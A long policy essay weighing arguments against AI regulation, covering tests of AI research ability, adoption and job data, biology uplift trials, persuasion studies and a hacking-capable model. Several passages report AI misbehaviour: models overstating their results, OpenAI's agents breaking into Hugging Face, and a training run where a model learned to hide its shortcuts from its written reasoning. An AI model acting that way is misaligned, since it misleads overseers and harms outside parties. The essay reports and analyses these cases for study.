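The best evidence for the sceptics comes from work that requires judging what is worth doing and whether the result is good. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

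This is directly relevant to self-improvement because researchers improve AI by inventing training methods. But it is only one task, and the human method was presumably a success among many failed ideas from other people. A fair comparison would also include how often a human researcher with the same budget invents something as good.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two research questions that humans had already answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering for both, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, but in neither case was writing and running the code the obstacle.

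In November, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model did any task to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to improve itself.

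The same test supports the sceptics less than its headline suggests. When Epoch's staff graded the work by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did as well as a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable and Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so the 17-point gap between them on this test shows how much benchmarks can overstate or understate a model's performance on such work.

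METR's November update found a similar weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so their judgement may be behind their other abilities but still improving.

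Companies' own records show how AI agents perform in everyday research. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. The Rundown AI reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in. In November, agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This suggests a time horizon of roughly three hours on real work, about a ninth of the 27 hours that METR measured.

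Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much bigger gap for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, a success rate that matters more to anyone who has to rely on the result. He compares the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's internal records for the same models. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

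Part of that gap comes from the forecasters' extrapolation rather than METR's tests. The forecasters extrapolated a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models in September, whereas METR measured at most 27 hours at 50% success for public models in November. But even a ninefold gap is a good reason not to read METR's chart as a description of ordinary work.

How reassuring the gap is depends on whether it is closing. If real work lags behind METR's tasks by a constant factor of 9, the lag is about 11 months at the current doubling time, and a factor of 33 makes it about 18 months. A delay that short would hardly help an argument against regulation. If real horizons are growing more slowly than METR's, as Naam believes, the lag gets longer every month and his scepticism becomes much more important. Four months of data from one company are not enough to show whether the lag is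 constant or growing.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) accepts much of the sceptics' evidence. He has long argued that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how useful they are at work, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030. His position is consistent if AI research can supply the missing abilities, but the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues put that in doubt.

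### Scepticism about direction and about speed

The philosopher Dan Williams, who counts himself a sceptic, separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that AI is becoming able to do more and more of what people do, including AI research. The second is that this will produce superintelligence and transform the world within a few years. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments challenge only the speed and scale of change, not its direction. They may show that self-improvement will be slower or that AI's abilities will stay more uneven. He adds that none of these arguments is decisive, and that governments should take seriously the possibility that the sceptics are wrong.

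The evidence of 2026 fits his distinction well. LeCun's table example, Marcus's claim about a wall and Hattiangadi's argument were about the direction of progress, and the proofs and time horizons contradict most of what they claimed. Naam's argument is about speed, and both the tests of open-ended research and the slow spread of AI through the economy support it.

Premise 2 of the argument against intervention needs scepticism about direction. Scepticism about speed alone supports only the claim that current methods won't supply dangerous abilities soon, which leads to a weaker conclusion. A person who expects such abilities in 2035 can reasonably oppose pacing in 2027, because the delay would come before researchers had anything dangerous to study. That reason does not apply to testing or disclosure, which would show whether the 2035 estimate was reasonable. Naam himself complains that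 Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and he wants all frontier companies to publish what the public would need to judge how fast AI is improving.

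## The claim that AI is an ordinary technology, and data on its use

Someone can expect AI to become far more capable and still think its effects will arrive slowly enough for society to adjust. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. Their argument against restricting AI development runs roughly like this:

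1. AI does good or harm mainly when people put it to use, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. Getting from a new method to widespread use takes decades, because something slows every stage.
3. Institutions therefore have time to adapt, and people can keep control of AI by ordinary means.
4. Confining powerful AI to a few approved developers would be very hard to enforce and would make society more fragile.
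5. Therefore governments should regulate how people use AI and protect whatever it might damage, instead of restricting its development.

Data on adoption can test premise 2. Premise 1 matters more to anyone who fears a catastrophe.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new methods, such as large language models, from building products and from diffusion, the gradual spread of those products as people change how they work.

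AI capabilities can be invented very quickly, but making a product reliable can take much longer. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because a car that practises on public roads can kill people.

Most tests of AI agents don't measure whether an agent succeeds at the same tasks every time. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks might always succeed at the same 70%, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail at any task three times in ten, in which case somebody has to check everything. In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) reports that the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

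Diffusion is slower still, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to spot patients whom doctors were already treating. Organisations also change slowly when no lives are at stake. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power. The large gains took about 40 years, because owners had to rebuild their factories around the production line and change how they hired and trained workers.

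Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may increase indefinitely, but they think people can still limit its power, because people decide what each system can access. A company can give an AI system only the access it needs, audit it, and install cut-offs that stop it when it crosses a limit, as financial markets did after the Flash Crash of 2010. They argue that businesses will often want such controls anyway, since badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and that regulation should cover the cases where businesses don't. They cite the self-driving car company Cruise, which fell behind its more careful rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. They therefore accept licensing for some uses of AI, though they oppose it for developing models.

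### Resilience and nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means preventing harm by keeping a dangerous capability from most people, for example by requiring licences to build models or banning open-weight ones. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening the systems that attackers would target. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, so training it to refuse such requests will either obstruct honest users or fail to stop many criminals. Email filters and browser warnings help protect people regardless of who wrote the message.

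Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect nonproliferation to fail because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would do harm where it succeeded. If most software relied on a few models, a flaw in one model could expose all the software that relied on it, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Few people outside the approved companies would have the access to models they need to study safety.

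Part of their objection is moral. They think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people because of contested beliefs that others can reasonably reject, and they don't think forecasts of superintelligence are firm enough to meet this standard. But the belief that a model is safe enough to release can also be contested, and strangers could be harmed if it is wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that would help whichever side is right about superintelligence. These include incident reporting, whistleblower protection, transparency requirements for developers and more research on risks. The California and New York laws fit this list quite well. Someone who accepts their thesis should therefore oppose a ban or general licensing, but has little reason to oppose those laws.

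### Capability results and the thesis

This thesis allows for AI far more advanced than today's, so a new benchmark score doesn't refute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it would apply even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. Narayanan was more cautious in a July 2026 talk, calling the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through self-improvement. He also said language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. The mathematical proofs of that autumn make this last claim doubtful, but he could give it up and keep the rest of the thesis.

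The original essay does predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at two tasks, forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction still holds, but only barely. In a comparison that Ben Wilson published for the forecasting site Metaculus in December 2026, ten professional forecasters statistically tied with the ten best bots. The professionals had led by 20 points per question in spring 2025.

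*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test of this kind because people often give to charity willingly. Their objection is reasonable, but it leaves their prediction about persuasion hard to test, since few researchers could ethically try to persuade people to harm themselves.

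### Thompson's objection and the three marks

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts about half of the thesis. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he calls the original essay one of the wisest things he has read about AI. He notes that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable.

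But he thinks AI's dangers are abnormal. Models gain abilities in training that even their developers didn't expect, so nobody can know from the history of other technologies what a model will be able to do in hacking or biology. He concludes that the government may need extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They list three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

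1. It is precautionary. It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harm, and it is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive remedy exists.
2. It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product criminals misuse.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

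An intervention needn't have all three marks to count as extraordinary. The more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that controls on AI would have to keep escalating. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, constant inspection and even military confrontation, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no similar bottleneck for AI. Because open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months, limits on frontier companies' releases soon stop working. Governments would then have to restrict open-weight models and online access to capable ones, and might go on to control what researchers publish. Narayanan and Kapoor ask anyone who wants extraordinary powers to say where they would stop.

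That is a fair demand, but their examples don't show that controls always grow. The US government eventually abandoned its restrictions on encryption software. A 1995 bill would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online, but Congress passed a much narrower version. Frontier training also depends on specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restrictions on chips delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. But they also see value in testing models before release if it gives defenders more time to prepare, so a delay of a few months may be useful.

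Slow diffusion supports their claims about jobs and growth, but the essay concedes that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital has to train staff and satisfy regulators before it relies on a new model, whereas a criminal can start using it the day it comes out. Their case against restricting models to prevent misuse therefore depends on the offence-defence balance, or whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They are fairly hopeful about software, because defenders made good use of earlier automatic tools for finding flaws, but they admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. Their real disagreement with Thompson is about whether defenders can keep up, which adoption data can't settle.

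### Incident reports and release licences

The three marks separate proposals that opponents of regulation often treat alike.

| Mark | Duty to report serious incidents | Licence for each model release |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary | No, it applies after something has gone wrong | Yes, it holds back every model until officials approve it |
| Restricts people who aren't responsible | Hardly, since writing a report restricts very little | Yes if the danger is misuse by criminals, no if it is an accident with the developer's own system |
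| Bypasses normal government | No, if a legislature passes it | No, if a legislature passes it; yes, if a president imposes it by emergency order |

A reporting duty like California's has essentially none of the marks. The commentator James Pethokoukis makes a similar distinction in the title of *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026).

A licensing requirement is always precautionary, but whether it burdens the innocent depends on the source of the danger. If a terrorist used a model to plan an attack, the requirement would restrict the developer and its honest customers because of someone else's crime. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, however, no outside criminal took part, so a licensing requirement would have restricted the company whose own system did the damage.

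Governments already license new medicines in this way. The rules are precautionary, but they bind the manufacturer and rest on ordinary legislation, and most people accept them. The marks help in judging how much justification a rule needs, but not whether that justification exists. Someone who thinks frontier AI is very dangerous could agree that licensing is extraordinary and still want it.

### How much people use AI

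The US Census Bureau runs the most frequent large survey of business use of AI. Every two weeks it sends questions to about 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then changed the question to cover AI use in any business function, which raised the figure to about 18%.

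On the new question, the share of businesses using AI reached 19.8% in early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By the start of December it was 25.0%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, which was 2.3 points above what firms had predicted six months earlier. If growth continued at this rate of about three quarters of a percentage point a month, half of American businesses would use AI in about three years, which is quick compared with the adoption of electricity.

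Many firms that use AI use it only lightly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms using it rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

Other surveys cover different groups. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Gallup asks US employees how often they use AI at work, and its latest findings are in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026). A separate study involving Gallup measured weekly use, according to *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026). *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues,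 2026) draws on a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026.

| Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executives in four countries | Their firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| US employees | At work, at least a few times a year | 53% |
| US workers | For work, at least once a month | 45% |
| US employees | At least once a week | 28% |
| US businesses | In any function, in the past two weeks | 25% |
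| US employees | At work, every day | 16% |

Both sides can cite figures from these surveys. Together, the surveys suggest that most people's workplaces have some AI but few people depend on it. Even the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Averages can also hide a small group of heavy users. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 9% of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all hours saved. These are workers' own estimates, and people may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI.

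### Profits and jobs

So far the effects on firms are small. In McKinsey's survey for *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and this share had stopped growing. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three years. According to Tabarrok, when the Census Bureau asked businesses about the previous six months, 2.3% said AI had increased their employment, 2.0% said AI had reduced it, and nearly all the rest reported no change.

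Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg points out that this count leaves out vacancies that companies decided not to fill. It also includes any layoffs that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway. Narayanan says that in every case he and Kapoor examined, the company was under financial pressure.

Hiring of young people may be a better early sign, because firms can stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford estimated in August 2026 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in jobs highly exposed to AI was about 19% below its expected level, according to *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026). The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than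 in others since late 2022, though total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, in a study that Head Topics covered in November. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, such as a weak economy. All of these studies compare occupations that differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI, and none is an experiment, so they can't show how much of the gap AI caused.

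Most of this evidence fits premise 2, that diffusion is slow. But a few years of data can't show that the process will take decades, and the calm in the labor market may be temporary. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a finding by Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs that companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026. If that is the start of a recession, 2027 will be a much harder test of the premise than 2026 was.

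### Dangers that don't wait for adoption

Premise 1, that harm comes from use and not development, has held up less well. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any business had adopted them. The original essay argued that organisations would trust a system with important decisions only after it had behaved well in less important ones. A laboratory skips that safeguard when it gives powerful tools to an agent it has barely tested.

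Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running an agent inside a company is a kind of use, and that ordinary security should have contained the agent. That may be right, but rules on use would then have to apply inside the laboratory, where they would start to resemble rules on development.

Adoption data also provide little information about AI research inside a few companies. A laboratory that develops a better coding agent can use it immediately, without persuading a hospital to adopt it or retraining an industry. A few thousand people could automate their own work without noticeably changing national statistics. METR's evidence that research at Anthropic has sped up is therefore compatible with three quarters of American businesses not using AI.

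Narayanan answers that even self-improving AI would run into limits outside the laboratory, such as the length of medical trials. This is a good reason to doubt that a breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work or cure every disease. It is much less reassuring about a system that could break into computers and copy itself, because it could do so without patients or customers.

Slow diffusion also weakens the accelerationists' case against pacing. Narayanan argues that the economic potential of AI already exists, and that firms will realise it through decades of reorganisation rather than through the next model. If so, most businesses would lose little from a year without more capable models, because they would still be learning to use the current ones. Narayanan himself objects to restricting development on the ground that defenders need powerful AI too.

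### Who pays for resilience

If governments don't restrict models, someone has to protect what the models could damage. The May 2026 essay recommends AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, better screening of synthetic biology orders, and tracking of dangerous materials. Hospitals and small towns can't do much of this without public money.

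Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the US government's response "underwhelming". They found no concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate support. Their example of progress was a letter in which members of Congress urged better coordination on cyber risks. Companies had done more. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to a powerful model so they could secure their software, and OpenAI offered cybersecurity grants. Narayanan and Kapoor consider both important but insufficient.

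They think governments neglect resilience because restrictions are easier to impose. A president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies, whereas resilience requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to work together, which they say the federal government does badly. Their argument is therefore awkward for anyone who opposes regulation on the grounds that governments are incompetent, since resilience demands more competence than a simple restriction does.

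They also expect that without heavy investment in resilience, policymakers will end up taking extraordinary measures that are "more onerous and less effective". Their case against restricting models therefore weakens the longer governments leave hospitals and power grids exposed.

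## The claim that misuse and misbehaviour are manageable, and controlled experiments

Hospitals and power grids need less protection if AI gives their attackers little help. Many opponents of regulation think that this is so, and that developers can keep the models themselves out of trouble. Their argument can be put like this:

1. AI models add little to what bad actors can already do.
2. Developers can make models behave as intended, and will do so without a law that compels them.
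3. Existing law can deal with the harm that remains.
4. Therefore new restrictions on frontier AI would cost more than they are worth.

Premise 1 concerns people who use an obedient model to do harm, and premise 2 concerns models that do harm nobody asked for. The argument depends on both. Experiments can test much of premise 1 but only half of premise 2, because an experiment may show that a safety method works but not that companies will use it.

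### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. To measure it, researchers recruit volunteers and assign them at random to two groups. One group gets the model and the internet, while the control group gets only the internet. The control group matters because much of what a chatbot can explain is also on Wikipedia or YouTube. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more able or more determined than people who don't. The researchers decide beforehand what counts as success, and often report the result as a ratio:

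uplift = share who succeed with AI / share who succeed without it

A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference. How much a higher ratio matters depends on how often people would succeed without the model. Suppose that without AI, terrorists would carry out a serious biological attack once in 50 years. A ratio of 1.4 would mean an attack once in about 36 years, and a ratio of 4 would mean one every 12 or 13 years, even if AI did not lead more people to try.

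### Trials in biology laboratories

By early 2025, models were doing extremely well on written biology tests. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and rarely write down, so a good written answer might not help a beginner much.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,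 without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The uplift, meaning the ratio of the two success rates, was 0.79. With only nine successes in total, the margin of error runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered people's chances or more than doubled them. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated an uplift of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. However, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' opinion of the models fell over the weeks.

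Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. In early sessions, ChatGPT also misled novice volunteers by repeatedly instructing them to press a red button that their machines did not have.

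A study of computer-based tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts also tried. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards, which weakens the case for relying on refusals.

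| Trial | People | What counted as success | With AI | Internet only | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Completing the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Growing healthy cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Making the protein at the first attempt | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not comparable | Accuracy on computer-based problems | – | – | 4.16 |

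The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This suggests that tacit knowledge protects the public, but a later study of the Active Site records, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), casts doubt on how much. It examined one task in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, a step that needs no manual skill. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly but only 12 of them finished the task, so a lack of manual skill seemed to be the obstacle. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method. The success rate for the hands-on work was therefore as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, instead of 21%. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models.

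Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, which works to prevent such misuse and so has a reason to stress the danger, but the recount is based on notebooks rather than opinion.

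The participants in both laboratory trials were beginners. A trained biologist already has the manual skills and may lack only the knowledge that models supply best. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by one of the organisers of the Active Site trial, calls for trials with experts and for a new round of trials every six months. Without new trials, the evidence for premise 1 comes from tests of models that are more than a year old.

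### Persuasion

A political campaign or a swindler could also use AI to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in written conversations about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did paid research and earned bonuses for success. A conversation with a debater moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. A conversation with AI moved it by 4.6 points more than one with a debater.

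The researchers traced this advantage to the volume of text the AI produced. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match, it tied with debaters who had extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. In the donation experiment described earlier, where people could give from a £1 bonus, AI raised the average gift by 21p and professional canvassers raised it by 7p.

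Five to ten months later, the shift in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving after about four and a half months.

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to sit through the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot with the usual features. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's opinion of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it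 by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote, these shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

One reason is that 40 per cent of the first group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features that nudged users towards economic topics. If the hints affected only the people who saw them, the effect on those people was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations. That is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so the hints must also have been much weaker.

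This is good evidence for premise 1 if the fear is that a company will secretly steer its users. It is weaker evidence about a campaign or a fraudster who contacts people directly and argues openly. Hackenburg and colleagues report that some campaigns already do this. A shift of one point could also decide a very close vote, though the margin of error on that figure runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

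### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

One would expect AI to help hackers more than it helps terrorists or propagandists, because hacking requires neither manual skill nor a receptive audience. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release, and gave it only to the organisations in Project Glasswing so that they would have a head start on fixing security flaws.

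Some critics suspected a publicity stunt. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw in a program from exploit development, which means working out how to use a known flaw. On about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months.

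The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. In May, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at more than three and a half times the 2025 rate. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and more searching with any good tool will find more flaws. Separating the effect of a better model from that of more searching would require giving similar teams the same budget and an older model. In curl, a software project that had already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

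Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

Whether defenders gained from their head start depends on how fast they fixed what they found, because attackers can use a flaw until defenders install a repair. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, and that checking and repairing them had become the slow part. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none had been repaired and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Five months into the project, the security company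 VulnCheck counted 202 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public record. That record covers only the flaws Anthropic has disclosed, so the share repaired overall may be higher.

Premise 1 is hard to maintain for hacking, although no catastrophe followed when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was two or three months ahead of the same trend. Anthropic's decision to hold its model back gives some support to premise 2, since no law required it. But Anthropic had a lead of a few months at the time, and a competitor could have made the opposite choice.

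### Optimism about alignment

The best-known arguments that developers can make AI behave date from 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model and some campaigners wanted to stop anyone from training a better one. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that such a pause would backfire:

1. Engineers make complicated systems safe by testing them, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it.
2. This should work very well for AI, because researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a child's brain.
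3. It will keep working as long as AI improves gradually.
4. A pause would leave researchers with only weak models to test, while chips went on improving, so that AI would leap forward when the pause ended.
5. Therefore a pause would make AI more dangerous.

She supported premise 4 by pointing out that researchers had no general-purpose model worth studying before 2020, and she thought the theories they produced then had done little good. She also estimated that chip performance for a given price doubles every two and a half years, so a ten-year pause would end with chips that offer 16 times the performance for the same price. Over the one or two years that Amodei has in mind, the same rate would multiply performance by only 1.3 to 1.7. Better algorithms would add to that, but Amodei's plan lets training continue, so researchers would not be stuck with weak models.

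Belrose and Quintin Pope developed premise 2 in their essay "AI is easy to control" and estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Under the break-even assumptions used earlier for accelerationism, a one-year delay at that level of risk is worthwhile only if the year's research removes more than a third of the risk. Anyone who shares their estimate therefore has a good reason to oppose pacing.

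However, people can read the numbers in a network without understanding them. Training changes the numbers in whatever direction improves a score, so it removes a bad habit only if the habit lowers the score. Another reply, *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, accepts that a clever AI can work out what people want, but objects that it may not care. It also says that first theories usually fail, and that people may not get to learn from a failure with a very powerful AI.

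Belrose answered that gradual progress allows many small failures before a large one. She accepted that nearly all the danger of catastrophe lies in sudden jumps. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is therefore a problem for her argument, because AI that improves itself could cause a jump even without a pause.

### Experiments on model behaviour

Recent experiments provide some of the optimists' best evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues set AI agents to work as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. If this also works on large models, the same progress that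 makes AI more dangerous could make safety research much faster.

Researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures. An agent can try hundreds of remedies when a score shows which ones help, but there is no such score for a problem nobody has noticed.

A score can also reward the wrong thing. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it penalised a model for taking shortcuts. By accident, the penalty also applied to the reasoning that the model writes before answering. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

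A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose careful work earns a model 0.7 points on average and a shortcut earns 0.9, with a penalty of 0.3 if the written reasoning mentions the shortcut:

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Works carefully | 0.7 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it | 0.9 |

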